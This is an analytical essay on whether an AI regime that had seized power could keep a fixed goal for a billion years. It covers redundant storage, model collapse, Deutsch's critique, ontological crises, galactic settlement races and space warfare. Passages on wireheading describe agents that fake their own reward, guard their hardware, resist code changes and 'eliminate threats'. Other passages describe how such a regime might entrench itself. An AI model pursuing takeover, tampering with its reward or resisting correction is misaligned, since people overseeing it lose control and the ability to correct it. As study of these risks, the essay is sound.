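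Finnveden and colleagues cite a calculation of how much storage this would take. It assumes a fault rate of 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> per bit per day, and that once a day the computer takes a vote among the copies and resets them to match the result. A petabyte would hold about 500 AI models with a trillion parameters each, at two bytes per parameter.

At that fault rate, a petabyte stored only once would pick up about 120,000 wrong bits a day. Over a billion years, each bit would flip more than five times on average, with about a 0.4% chance of never flipping, so its final value would be essentially random.

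With three copies, a bit goes wrong if two of its copies flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the chance per day is 3 × (1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup>)<sup>2</sup>, or about 7 × 10<sup>−22</sup>. Multiplying by 365 billion days and 8 quadrillion bits gives about 2 million errors. With five copies, three have to flip on the same day. There are ten ways to choose the three, and the same multiplication gives about 0.0001 expected errors, or a 99.99% chance that the petabyte survives intact.

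| Copies of each bit | Expected wrong bits in the petabyte after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 quadrillion (half of them) |
| 3 | 2 million |
| 5 | 0.0001 |
| 7 | 0.000000000000005 |

The fault rate comes from a weak source, a reply on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It also describes ordinary working memory, not hardware designed to last a billion years. But the conclusion hardly depends on the exact rate. If faults were a hundred times more common, five copies would no longer be enough, but seven would leave only about a 1 in 2 million chance of any error. At the original rate, seven copies would keep the petabyte intact for 100 trillion years, roughly when the last stars will burn out, with about a 1 in 2 billion chance of any error.

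Storing everything five or seven times is also wasteful. Finnveden and colleagues point out that better codes protect a long message as a whole instead of repeating each bit. In theory, such codes can make the chance of error arbitrarily small while lengthening the message by only a small constant factor.

None of this would protect the data if an earthquake destroyed the computer, so the calculation also assumes five sites, each with a full set of five copies. Each site has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, or about one loss every three years, and the regime replaces a lost set within a day. The chance that all five sites fail on the same day at any point in a billion years is about 0.04%. Storing one petabyte of data this way takes 25 petabytes of storage.

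### Faults with a shared cause

These figures hold only if faults are independent. That assumption is reasonable for cosmic rays, since one that hits a chip doesn't affect another chip a thousand kilometres away. Finnveden and colleagues say the assumption fails for larger events. A meteor that hits a computer affects every bit at once, and no code stored only on that computer can survive it.

Sites can share a cause of failure too. Over a billion years, individual sites would lose their data about 1.8 billion times in total across the five sites. If just one in a billion of those losses came from something that wiped out all five sites at once, the chance that the data survived would fall from 99.96% to about 16%. Adding a sixth site wouldn't help if the same cause could reach it.

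Software may be the most likely shared cause. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket carried two guidance computers so that one could take over if the other failed. Both ran the same program, and both shut down when it tried to store a number that was too large. The rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. A faulty repair program could likewise overwrite the petabyte at every site on the same night, and voting among the copies would not detect the error because every copy would contain it.

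A regime could run different programs on different hardware at different sites, and install updates at one site long before the others. It could also keep some copies offline and, eventually, some on other planets. These precautions make a shared failure less likely, but nobody can calculate by how much, because the dangerous causes include ones nobody has thought of. The 99.99% figure is therefore a good estimate of the risk from random bit flips but a poor guide to the total risk.

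Finnveden and colleagues reply that large failures are rare and usually easy to notice, because they break something visible instead of subtly changing a goal. A shared fault is therefore more likely to destroy the regime or force it to rebuild than to leave it running with slightly different values.

### Maintenance and faulty checkers

The regime would have to keep taking the daily votes. If it stopped, a petabyte stored five times over would probably contain an error after about 400 years, even if the hardware kept working. A disk left alone for long enough would also lose its magnetism, and no error-correcting code can recover data from a blank disk. So the regime would need power stations, chip factories and repair robots for as long as it wanted to keep its goal. Those machines would depend on software, which the regime could also protect with copies and votes.

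A collapse that lasted a thousand years could therefore damage the stored goal even if some machines survived. But the collapse itself would be a bigger threat to the AI regime than the errors in its stored goal.

The device that counts the votes can also make mistakes. John von Neumann, the mathematician after whom the probes are named, studied this problem in 1952. Suppose that each of three inputs is wrong with probability *δ*, and that the voting device gives the opposite of the majority with probability *ε*. Its output is then wrong with probability

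*δ*′ = *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*δ*<sup>2</sup> − 2*δ*<sup>3</sup>)

If 1% of inputs are wrong and the device fails one time in a thousand, about 0.13% of its outputs are wrong. When three such outputs go into another vote, the error rate falls to about 0.1% and stays there however many votes follow. Errors don't build up as long as the device fails less than one time in six and the inputs start out accurate enough. Accurate ribosomes settle at a stable error rate in much the same way.

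An error rate of 0.1% would still be far too high for a mind. Von Neumann's solution was to carry each signal on a bundle of wires and take the majority value. If each of 99 wires has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that most of them are wrong is negligible. Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar method for long computations, in which several machines perform each step and pass on the most common result. The number of machines needed for each step grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 10<sup>20</sup> steps to 10<sup>40</sup> would only double it.

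Formation Research, a group that works on lock-in, accepts that AI systems could preserve values almost perfectly and suggests deliberately building in faults. Developers might add random noise to a model's numbers while it runs, or make it restart regularly. The group admits that noise would probably make the model worse at everything else, and that a system able to change its own design could remove the restarts. A regime that had taken over the world could presumably remove them too.

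### Whether redundancy costs too much

If an AI power had to store everything 25 times, 24/25 of its storage would hold duplicates. A rival that didn't do this could use the same hardware to store or compute far more, so competition might favour AI powers that guard less carefully against errors.

However, the power would need this much protection only for a few crucial files, such as the minds that make its most important decisions. Twenty-five petabytes would fit on about a thousand of today's larger hard disks, a small share of the storage in even one large data centre. The power could give the rest of its files, such as weather records and factory logs, ordinary protection.

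A rival that took less care to prevent errors might not gain much from it. Random errors are more likely to break a system than to give it a different, equally coherent goal, just as mutations are more likely to harm an animal than to make it a better competitor. Errors might also split a power into opposing factions, which a united enemy could defeat one by one. Any power would want to prevent that, whether or not it cared about keeping its original goal.

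A ruler without rivals could still accept some risk in return for more storage. That would make sense if it cared much more about the next century than about the next billion years. A patient ruler would have little reason to take that risk, because the crucial files would take up only a tiny share of its resources.

### Successors trained on their predecessors' output

Error correction only keeps stored bits the same. It doesn't stop goals from drifting as a system learns, and many successors wouldn't be copies. Copying a model's file preserves its numbers exactly, but training a new model on text the old one wrote produces only an approximation. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models got steadily worse when this was repeated over several generations. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text written by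 the one before it. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

When models train on text written by earlier models, rare material tends to disappear first. If a fact comes up on one page in a million and a model writes 100,000 pages for its successor, there is about a 90% chance that none of them mentions it. In that case, neither the successor nor any later model can learn the fact from that text. If an AI regime trained its successors this way, they might learn how its goal applies to everyday cases but not to unusual ones.

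When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original articles in each round of training, the models got only slightly worse. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two ways of training each generation, either replacing the old data with new data or adding the new data to the old. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When they kept all the earlier data, the *n*th generation added only 1/*n*<sup>2</sup> as much error as the first. The total error was therefore the first generation's multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds about 1.64 however many generations follow. Keeping the old data also prevented the decline in their experiments with language models.

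These experiments measured how well models predicted text or fitted data, not whether they kept a goal. But they suggest that a regime would be wise to keep its original training data and use it every time it trained a successor. Error correction could preserve that data for as long as the regime lasted. However, the data would cover only what its writers knew about. If they wrote it before anyone had thought of engines that move asteroids, it would contain no examples of how to judge them, and a successor would have to learn about such cases from whatever its predecessors had written.

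## The argument that a fixed goal cannot meet unforeseen problems

An AI regime could keep all its original data and still meet a problem that the data doesn't cover. The physicist David Deutsch's 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* gives a general theory of why this is a risk for any order that tries to stay the same.

Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that problems are inevitable. The problems people face in a century will depend partly on what they discover before then, and nobody can know a discovery before making it. Times Higher Education's review of the book describes his distinction between prediction, which is based on present knowledge, and prophecy, which is a failure to imagine what people will know later. Solutions also create new problems. *Book Review*, an essay on the book, quotes him describing the growth of knowledge as a transition "from problems to better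 problems".

To solve an unforeseen problem, people have to guess at explanations and criticise them until one holds up. They can't tell beforehand which accepted idea is wrong, so a society that protects some ideas from criticism may be protecting the mistaken one. Deutsch thinks a static society has to wage a "relentless struggle to prevent knowledge from growing", a phrase quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Dynamic vs Static Societies*. It can cope with familiar dangers, but eventually it meets an unfamiliar one and can't learn fast enough to survive.

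A society can also be in danger from something it already does. Around 1930, chemists developed CFCs to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs seemed safe until 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. A society that had banned new chemistry in 1950 would have kept releasing CFCs without knowing why more of its people were getting skin cancer.

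Deutsch's own example is Easter Island. According to the blog post *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* (2021), the islanders kept doing what they had always done as their situation got worse, and their society died. But this history is doubtful. In 2024 Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the genomes of 15 past islanders show no sign of a population collapse before Europeans arrived.

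Static cultures can also last a very long time. Early humans made hand axes to much the same design for over a million years. Deutsch's argument implies that such a culture will end eventually, but it gives no estimate of how soon. If a fatal surprise occurs once in a hundred million years on average, a static AI regime would still probably last long enough to settle the galaxy, provided it already knew how.

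### What Deutsch has to add

A regime with a fixed goal doesn't have to be a static society. The AI systems in the factory world could replace their theories of physics and redesign their factories as often as they liked, provided they kept output as their goal. Deutsch's argument applies to them only with the further premise that an agent can't be creative about means while something bars it from revising its ends.

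He has some grounds for this view. According to Physics Today's *The Beginning of Infinity*, the book's theme is that reasoning aimed at finding explanations has an unlimited ability to solve problems. A mind with that ability could examine any idea, including the idea that output matters. To prevent this, the regime would have to block a whole class of thoughts without knowing which ones a future problem might require.

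In the talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch held that AGIs would be people and that AI, as a kind of program, is the opposite of AGI. On this view, a superintelligence with a fixed goal would have to be either an obedient program that can't handle anything truly new or a person who might change their mind. He also said that trying to shackle an AGI's thinking is slavery. That is a moral objection, and it doesn't show that the shackles would fail, since people have kept slaves for thousands of years.

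The opposing view is what Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Suppose an AI that wants paper clips hears a brilliant argument that paper clips are worthless. It could understand the argument perfectly and even improve it, but it would still judge any change of goal by how many paper clips would result.

Evolution provides some evidence that a fixed standard doesn't prevent creativity. Natural selection has always favoured whatever leaves more descendants, yet it has produced eyes, wings and immune systems that can fight diseases none of our ancestors caught. Deutsch agrees that evolution creates knowledge, but he thinks only people create explanations, which apply far more widely. So his premise could still be true of minds that create explanations.

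People do change their goals, but this might not be what makes them creative. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments, probably because such shifts helped our ancestors reproduce. An AI with a different history might be just as inventive if its goals stayed fixed.

*Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* makes an objection similar to Deutsch's. It argues that the usual case for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. An AI beyond human control would need general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If general intelligence includes reflecting on ends, an AI clever enough to take over might also question its goal. However, an AI that can question its goal might not be inclined to drop it, and an AI with enough instrumental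 intelligence to win a war would be dangerous even if it never reflected on its goal.

The orthogonality thesis is also weaker than it sounds. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains that it claims only that at least one possible agent combines high intelligence with a given goal, and that it may not hold for every way of building agents. This is enough to argue that lasting lock-in is feasible, but it doesn't settle whether the AI systems that came out of training and seized power would be such agents. Deutsch's premise could be false in general and still be true of some of these systems.

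### When a goal's concepts stop fitting the world

Even an AI that never questioned its goal might have to reinterpret it. Suppose an AI knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum theory, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all. Until it translates its goal into that model, it can't tell which states of the world are better than others. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how those things behave.

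He proposes a way to translate the goal and tries it on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

The method looks for a translation *φ* that gives, for each square in the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each square in the old one. It also looks for a translation *φ*<sup>−1</sup> in the other direction. Let *T*<sup>*x*</sup> be the table of where action *x* takes the agent from each square and *A* the table of what it sees there, with 0 marking the old model and 1 the new. The best pair of translations minimises

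Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *D*(*T*<sub>1</sub><sup>*x*</sup> ‖ *φ*<sup>−1</sup>*T*<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup>*φ*) + *D*(*A*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *A*<sub>0</sub>*φ*) + Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *D*(*T*<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup> ‖ *φT*<sub>1</sub><sup>*x*</sup>*φ*<sup>−1</sup>) + *D*(*A*<sub>0</sub> ‖ *A*<sub>1</sub>*φ*<sup>−1</sup>)

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) measures how badly the predictions in *Q* would do if *P* were true, and it is zero when *P* and *Q* match. So the whole sum is small if the agent could use either model to predict what the other predicts. To find a small value, a computer starts with random translations and makes slight changes that reduce the sum until no slight change reduces it further.

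Each new square then gets the average score of the old squares it corresponds to. The table shows de Blanc's best result, along with what the same translation would do to a different goal, staying away from both ends:

| New square | Corresponding old square | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was to avoid the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 | 1 |
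| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect, but the match between the models is rough. If the agent is on new square 2 and moves right, the translation takes it to old square 2, and the old model moves it to old square 3. The reverse translation then puts it on new square 4 with a probability of about 72%, and on new square 3, where it would really be, with a probability of only 28%.

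The translation is also not unique. The computer reached several stopping points, and de Blanc reports the best from ten runs. He allows that, at a stretch, the agent might reasonably stand one step short of the right end, because the corridor is longer than the agent thought. And if the goal had been to stand as near the centre as possible, old squares 2 and 3 would have been equally good. Under the translated goal, new squares 2, 3 and 4 would be equally good, even though only square 3 is in the centre.

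A better search wouldn't always help. Suppose the agent lives on a ring of four identical squares and wants to stand on the one its builders labelled "north". It then replaces its model with another ring of four identical squares, with different labels. The method uses only the structure of the models, so the agent can match the rings in four ways, each turned by one more square. All four fit perfectly, and each puts "north" in a different place. The agent could break the tie by remembering where it had been standing, but the method doesn't use that information.

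De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also doesn't cover an agent that gets new sensors or new ways to act. A superhuman AI could probably do much better, but more computing power wouldn't give it an answer that its goal doesn't contain.

This could divide a regime. Members who adopted different translations could sincerely accuse each other of value drift. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having a central interpreter of the goal, which would make a ruling that everyone could follow when the right answer was unclear. The ruling might be arbitrary, but the regime would stay united.

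### An AI that fakes its own success

An AI could avoid the translation problem if its goal referred only to its own inputs. For example, its goal might be to maximise the number arriving on a certain wire, and the wire would still exist whatever the AI learned about atoms. But the AI would then have a reason to tamper with the wire to raise the number.

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this temptation in idealised agents with unlimited computing power. They gave each agent access to a "delusion box", a device that could change what it observed before the observation reached it. An agent that seeks reward can set the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Suppose it would otherwise average a reward of *r*, and it believes that the box exists with probability *p*. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Not using it is worth at most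 *pr* + (1 − *p*), so the agent will use the box once

*p* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

If the AI earns half the maximum reward honestly, it will cheat once it is more than 67% sure that the box exists. If it earns 90% honestly, it will cheat only once it is about 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau argue that agents built to reach a goal or to predict their observations would use the box too. A knowledge-seeking agent wouldn't use it consistently, because fake observations can't teach it anything about the world outside.

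A reward-seeking AI regime probably wouldn't collapse through this kind of self-deception, as a person might through addiction. Ring and Orseau note that the AI could still reason and receive information. It would only have to fake the reward, so it could keep watching for threats. They then consider a world that can rewrite the agent's code and so end its stream of perfect rewards. Under certain simplifying conditions, the reward-seeker's best strategy is the same as that of an agent that wants only to keep its code intact.

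Such an AI would have good reason to guard its power stations and keep people away from its hardware. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI systems don't value survival because, unlike living things, they have no drive to sustain themselves. Ring and Orseau's result suggests that an AI could behave as if it had this drive simply because it wanted reward.

Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are in a weaker position because they have to replace their observations, which leaves them unable to see the real world. Ring and Orseau think a goal-seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats before using the delusion box. An AI ruler that did this could last for a while in a world it had already subdued, but it would be helpless against anything new.

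A reward-seeker that still observed its real environment might also be unprepared for new dangers. The agents in Ring and Orseau's paper consider only a fixed number of future steps, so one that looked a thousand years ahead would ignore a danger two thousand years away. The paper also describes an environment that deletes a survival-seeking agent for one step whenever the agent tries a certain action. The agent eventually stops trying the action, so it never finds out whether the action has become safe.

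Several researchers have proposed ways to stop AI systems from faking their success. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent that treats reward as evidence about what it should value, not as the thing it values. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) suggests that an agent first infer a model of its environment and then calculate how good that environment is. The agent would gain nothing by faking an observation, because that wouldn't improve the environment.

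But Hibbard's agent has to match its goal to structures in a model that it learns, so it faces de Blanc's problem again. The model also has to be accurate, which *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* illustrates with the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. An AI designer therefore faces a trade-off, because defining the goal in terms of the world rather than the AI's inputs discourages cheating, but the goal may then need translating when the AI's ontology changes.

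### Whether to keep learning

A ruling AI that wants to keep its goal has to choose how much to learn. If it keeps learning, it may discover something that changes its goal or how it interprets that goal, but if it stops, it may meet a danger that it could have prevented with more knowledge.

Finnveden and colleagues say a regime could, as a last resort, halt philosophy and, in the extreme case, technology too. They think purely technological progress is not very likely to cause value drift, so most regimes that gave up philosophy could keep developing technology.

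In practice, it might be hard to stop philosophy without stopping technology. Suppose an engineer in the factory world invents a way to simulate goods at half the cost of making them, and argues that simulated goods count as output. The regime can't decide whether to use the invention without asking what it means by "output". It could ban simulated goods, but to block philosophy this way it would have to recognise every question of this kind, including any that exploited a flaw in its own reasoning.

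Accepting a safe but inferior option, as with the ban on asteroid engines, would work well for simulated goods, because the regime could keep making real ones. Deutsch's argument is stronger when the regime doesn't know which option is safe, as people didn't in 1950, when CFCs looked like the cautious choice.

A regime could avoid being stranded on Earth, the drawback that Finnveden and colleagues concede, by learning how to settle other planets before it halted technology. However, that would require much more research, and the risk that its goal would change would return for as long as the research lasted.

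The better choice depends on how long the regime wants to last. Suppose that a regime that stops learning faces a one-in-ten-million chance each year of a surprise it can't survive. Another regime keeps learning until it reaches technological maturity, with a 30% chance of losing its goal along the way, and faces no risk after that. These numbers are only an illustration:

| Time | Chance that the goal survives if the regime stops learning | Chance if it learns until maturity |
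|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 90% | at least 70% |
| 10 million years | 37% | 70% |
| 100 million years | 0.005% | 70% |

If the second regime reached maturity within the first million years, stopping would be safer for about 3.6 million years and more dangerous after that. A regime that cared about the next billion years should therefore accept a considerable risk to its goal to learn more.

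Deutsch would reject the assumption that learning can finish. He thinks knowledge can grow without limit, so there would always be new problems, and solving them would require discoveries that could upset a goal. Finnveden and colleagues expect major inventions to run out eventually, in which case a regime has to survive only one dangerous period of learning. If Deutsch is right, the danger might never end, though the risk could still shrink fast enough for the goal to survive.

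### Which goals are most exposed

A simple physical target should be fairly easy to carry over to a new model, because a new theory has to explain the observations that the old one got right. In 2019 physicists redefined the kilogram, replacing the mass of a metal cylinder near Paris with a definition based on a constant from quantum theory. The two definitions agreed to within about ten parts in a billion, so the target of an AI that wanted a million tonnes of iron would have changed by no more than about ten kilograms.

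An AI whose goal was to maximize something simple would be more vulnerable to this problem. If it were maximizing the number of paper clips, it would look for the object that took the fewest resources to make and still counted as one. A slight change in the definition, such as whether a paper clip has to be large enough to hold paper, could then change what it did with a whole planet.

Complex goals can become ambiguous in more ways. For most of history, doctors had little need to ask whether a person whose brain had permanently stopped working was still alive, because the heart soon stopped too. In the 1950s, ventilators made it possible for the heart to keep beating after the brain had stopped. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that people whose brains had permanently stopped working should count as dead. Doctors in Britain now look for the permanent loss of function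 in the brainstem, while most American states require it in the whole brain. An AI regime whose goal was to keep people alive would have faced the same choice, and the original idea of being alive would not have settled it.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that an organism's values come from many separate mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different contexts, so no single formula could replace them. If training gave an AI a similar mixture, the AI would have to work out how each part applied to a new situation and which parts mattered most. But a mixture also offers some protection against losing every goal at once. An AI that valued output, order and speed could lose its concept of order and still care about the other two, whereas an AI that wanted only to please a god would have nothing left to pursue if it concluded that no god existed.

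When the agent in the corridor walks to the fifth square, it is applying its original goal to new facts, so its values haven't drifted.

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the line between drift and a proper response to new facts depends on the goal. They also warn that their safeguards would suppress every kind of change, including changes through reflection and learning that many agents would want. A regime that guarded too strictly against drift might therefore fail to apply its goal properly. For instance, if it punished any agent that left the fourth square, it would permanently keep its agents away from the right end.

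Some discoveries lead to changes that are neither clearly drift nor clearly faithful to the original goal. Adopting one definition of death over the other is an example, because the original goal doesn't favour either. A sceptic can fairly say that the regime no longer has exactly the goal it started with. But the change would end the lock-in only if it gave the regime a goal that people wouldn't reject, and a new definition of "output" or "paper clip" probably wouldn't do that.

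## Whether one power could hold together across space

On Earth, a regime that had to decide whether simulated goods count as output could send its ruling everywhere in a fraction of a second. But the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across and nothing travels faster than light, so if the regime had settled the whole galaxy, a colony at one edge could wait 200,000 years for an answer from the other.

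Suppose a colony 60,000 light years from Earth decides that simulated goods do count, and rebuilds its star system to produce them. The interpreter on Earth has meanwhile ruled that they don't. Neither side hears of the other's decision for 60,000 years. If the colony's minds ran as fast as Hanson suggests emulated human minds might, they would have experienced 60 million years by then.

Much shorter delays weakened human empires. In colonial Spanish America, officials could set aside a royal order with the phrase "I obey but do not comply", on the grounds that a king several months away didn't know the local conditions.

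A sceptic can therefore argue that a regime this large would be many regimes. Each colony would have to judge new cases for itself, and its goals could drift independently of the others'. Earth might never find out, and could not correct the colony quickly if it did. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on deterrence between civilisations, points out that nobody can verify a statement sent across interstellar distances without going there. So a colony whose goals had changed could keep reporting that it was loyal.

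### What a central power could do in advance

The central power would have to secure most of its control over the colonies before the ships left. It could send each colony exact copies of the AI systems that rule Earth. Two identical systems with identical information give the same answer without communicating, just as two pocket calculators give the same square root of two.

The colonies wouldn't have identical information, though, because each would meet different problems and make different discoveries. The regime could forbid any colony to adopt a new interpretation of the goal until Earth had ruled on it. Even 200,000 years is only 0.02% of a billion years, so the regime could wait that long to decide a question like how to treat simulated goods, but not to respond to an emergency. Identical copies would also share any weakness to a corrupting argument.

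The regime could also base enforcement in the colonies. The safeguards that Finnveden and colleagues describe, such as saved judges and regular resets, don't need a signal from Earth. Forethought imagines probes that build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions, so Earth could send improved safeguards later. But every colony would have to devote resources to its own guards, and if they were strong enough to stop a rebellion, they could also rebel themselves. A young colony might have only a few copies of them at a single site.

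A more cautious regime could expand slowly, watching its first few colonies for 10,000 years before founding any more. It would lose little by waiting. On the standard model of cosmology, each year of delay puts roughly one in six billion of the galaxies still reachable from Earth permanently out of range, so a million years of delay would lose about 0.02% of them. Waiting would risk a large loss only if somebody else were racing for the same galaxies.

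Staying on Earth forever isn't a safe alternative to spreading through space. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) concludes that a civilisation much like today's is unlikely to persist into the distant future, partly because of slow astronomical changes.

### The race outward

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, analyses what happens if nobody controls expansion into space. A "seed", a ship able to found a colony, lands at a star. The colony grows and launches more seeds, and each unclaimed star goes to whoever arrives first. Hanson assumes that colonies can want different things and are free to act on what they want. He also assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in empty star systems, which seems plausible when ships travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

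Let *N* be the number of seeds a colony launches and *A* the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. On average, each colony then founds *G* = *N*/*A* new ones. If each hop covers a distance *x*, and a generation lasts a time *T* from one landing to the next, the colonists at the very front are those that achieve the highest

*x* / *T*, subject to *G* ≥ 1

If colonists at the front had *G* greater than one, some could leave a little earlier, launch fewer seeds and still avoid dying out. They would pull ahead and become the new front. This would continue until *G* fell to one, when only one of the seeds each colony launches survives to found another.

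Suppose the stars are 10 light years apart, ships travel at half the speed of light, and one seed in a thousand survives. A colony needs 30 years to build a thousand seeds, and the trip takes 20. The front then moves 10 light years every 50 years and crosses 60,000 light years in 300,000 years. If another lineage spends an extra ten years at each star producing goods for their own sake, it needs 360,000 years to cover the same distance and finds every star taken.

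This is a serious problem for lock-in because enforcement would be weakest at the front, far from Earth. The lineage in the example goes through 6,000 generations of colonies. A regime could try to prevent any differences from arising by using identical copies, but it would need an extremely low failure rate. If it founded 100 billion colonies, about one for every star in the galaxy, and one founding in a million produced a faster and less loyal lineage, there would be 100,000 such lineages. To expect fewer than one, the regime would need a rate below one in 100 billion.

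Hanson (2008) doesn't claim such a race is inevitable. He writes that how people's descendants treat the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. A regime that had already beaten every rival on Earth would be well placed to coordinate.

It could also avoid most of those generations by sending ships directly to distant targets. *Eternity in six hours*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, proposes launching probes from fixed, solar-powered installations, because rockets waste most of their energy pushing their own fuel. They calculate that about six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to begin settling the whole reachable universe. Forethought uses a similar figure of minutes or hours of solar output for sending small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and every galaxy within reach.

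By a rough calculation, six hours of the Sun's output could launch about 200 million 500-tonne probes at half the speed of light. The Sun gives out about 8 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules in that time, and each probe would carry about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> joules of kinetic energy. This assumes the launchers could turn a sixth of the sunlight into motion.

*Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's result depends on short hops, which allow many generations of selection, whereas long-range settlement allows few. It adds, however, that the long-range plan is not designed for maximum speed, so competition within a civilisation might lead to a different strategy. If the regime has no competitors when it launches, the probes can carry whatever goal it already has, and the race ends almost immediately.

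### Whether stars are easier to hold than to take

After settlement, colonies with different goals might fight. In an essay for *Nautilus*, the philosopher Phil Torres used ideas from evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that colonising the universe could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". The same disagreement arises for colonies of AI systems, and it depends largely on whether attack or defence takes fewer resources.

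In a defence-dominant world, holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. MacAskill writes in a Forethought essay that widespread settlement of space could plausibly make this condition permanent. The first owners of each star system could then keep it indefinitely, whether they got it by arriving first, by winning an auction or through some agreed scheme. They could later trade it or give it away, but the initial distribution would still strongly influence the final one.

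MacAskill acknowledges that defensive advantages have always been temporary. Castles, for example, protected their owners until attackers had better weapons. His argument therefore depends on defence having the advantage at technological maturity, when nobody can invent another weapon.

In a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin explains AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of this question. Millidge imagines a war between civilisations in two neighbouring galaxies, 2.5 million light years apart. Each civilisation uses the energy of all the stars in its galaxy and has nothing left to invent.

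The attacker could fire enormous lasers, whose beams would arrive without warning. But it would have to aim using light that had already travelled for 2.5 million years, and the beams would take another 2.5 million to get there. It could predict where a star would be by then, but not a habitat that kept changing its orbit at random. Fast projectiles could steer towards moving targets, but the defender would have up to about a quarter of a million years' warning of one travelling at 90% of the speed of light, and would only have to push it slightly off course. An invasion fleet would have to brake, which would reveal its position for thousands of years, and then fight a defender whose factories were all nearby.

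Wiblin concludes that a prepared defender would probably survive and that the attacker would use up more resources than it could gain. Even an AI that wanted only paper clips would make more of them by leaving its neighbours alone. He expects the universe to become a "stable patchwork" in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first, with the shares decided in a few million years.

An anonymous online critique, *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, accepts the conclusion but disputes much of the reasoning. One objection is that a laser beam spreads as it travels. Its radius on arrival is about 1.22*λL*/*D*, where *λ* is the wavelength, *L* the distance and *D* the width of the mirror. An infrared beam with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, sent from a mirror 1,000 km wide, would have a radius of about 29 million km after crossing between the galaxies. Focusing the beam on a target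 a few hundred kilometres across would take a mirror, or an array acting as one, around 100 million km wide.

Fixed targets would still be in danger. Wiblin assumes the attacker has 10<sup>35</sup> watts. Even spread over that much wider, less precise beam, this power would be almost 30 billion times as intense as sunlight on Earth, and a planet in the beam would not survive.

The critique's complaint that Millidge assumes two equal sides matters more for lock-in. A colony that landed a century ago would have few factories and probably no warning system, so an older power might destroy it easily. The defender's advantage also depends on distance. If two stars are ten light years apart, an attacker's information is only 20 years out of date when its laser hits, compared with 5 million years between the galaxies. Wiblin agrees that distance helps the defender, so his case for stable galaxies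 only partly supports MacAskill's claim about star systems.

Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues that conflict in space favours the side that seizes the initiative. He writes about the military forces of present-day states, whose satellites are close together by interstellar standards. Another deterrent applies only at larger scales. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) discusses models of conflict between civilisations in which an attacker can't rule out that a more advanced civilisation is watching and will respond.

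If defenders do have the advantage, control of territory will be stable, but the owners' goals may still change. A colony whose goals had drifted would be as hard for Earth to reconquer as a loyal colony would be for an enemy to capture. A regime that wanted to correct its colonies by force would have to do so before they could defend themselves.

### The expansion of the universe

Gravity holds nearby galaxies together in groups. The Milky Way and Andromeda are in the same group and will stay together, but the space between groups is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Two settlements now a billion light years apart could exchange signals for roughly another 50 billion years. A signal sent after that would never arrive, because the remaining distance would grow faster than the signal could travel.

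This would end any central control over more than one group of galaxies. Earth could no longer send orders, inspectors or better safeguards to a colony in another group, and the colony could no longer ask for help. But outsiders, including hostile aliens and former allies whose goals had drifted, could not reach the colony either. If its AI systems still had their original goal, the remaining dangers would all lie within its own group.

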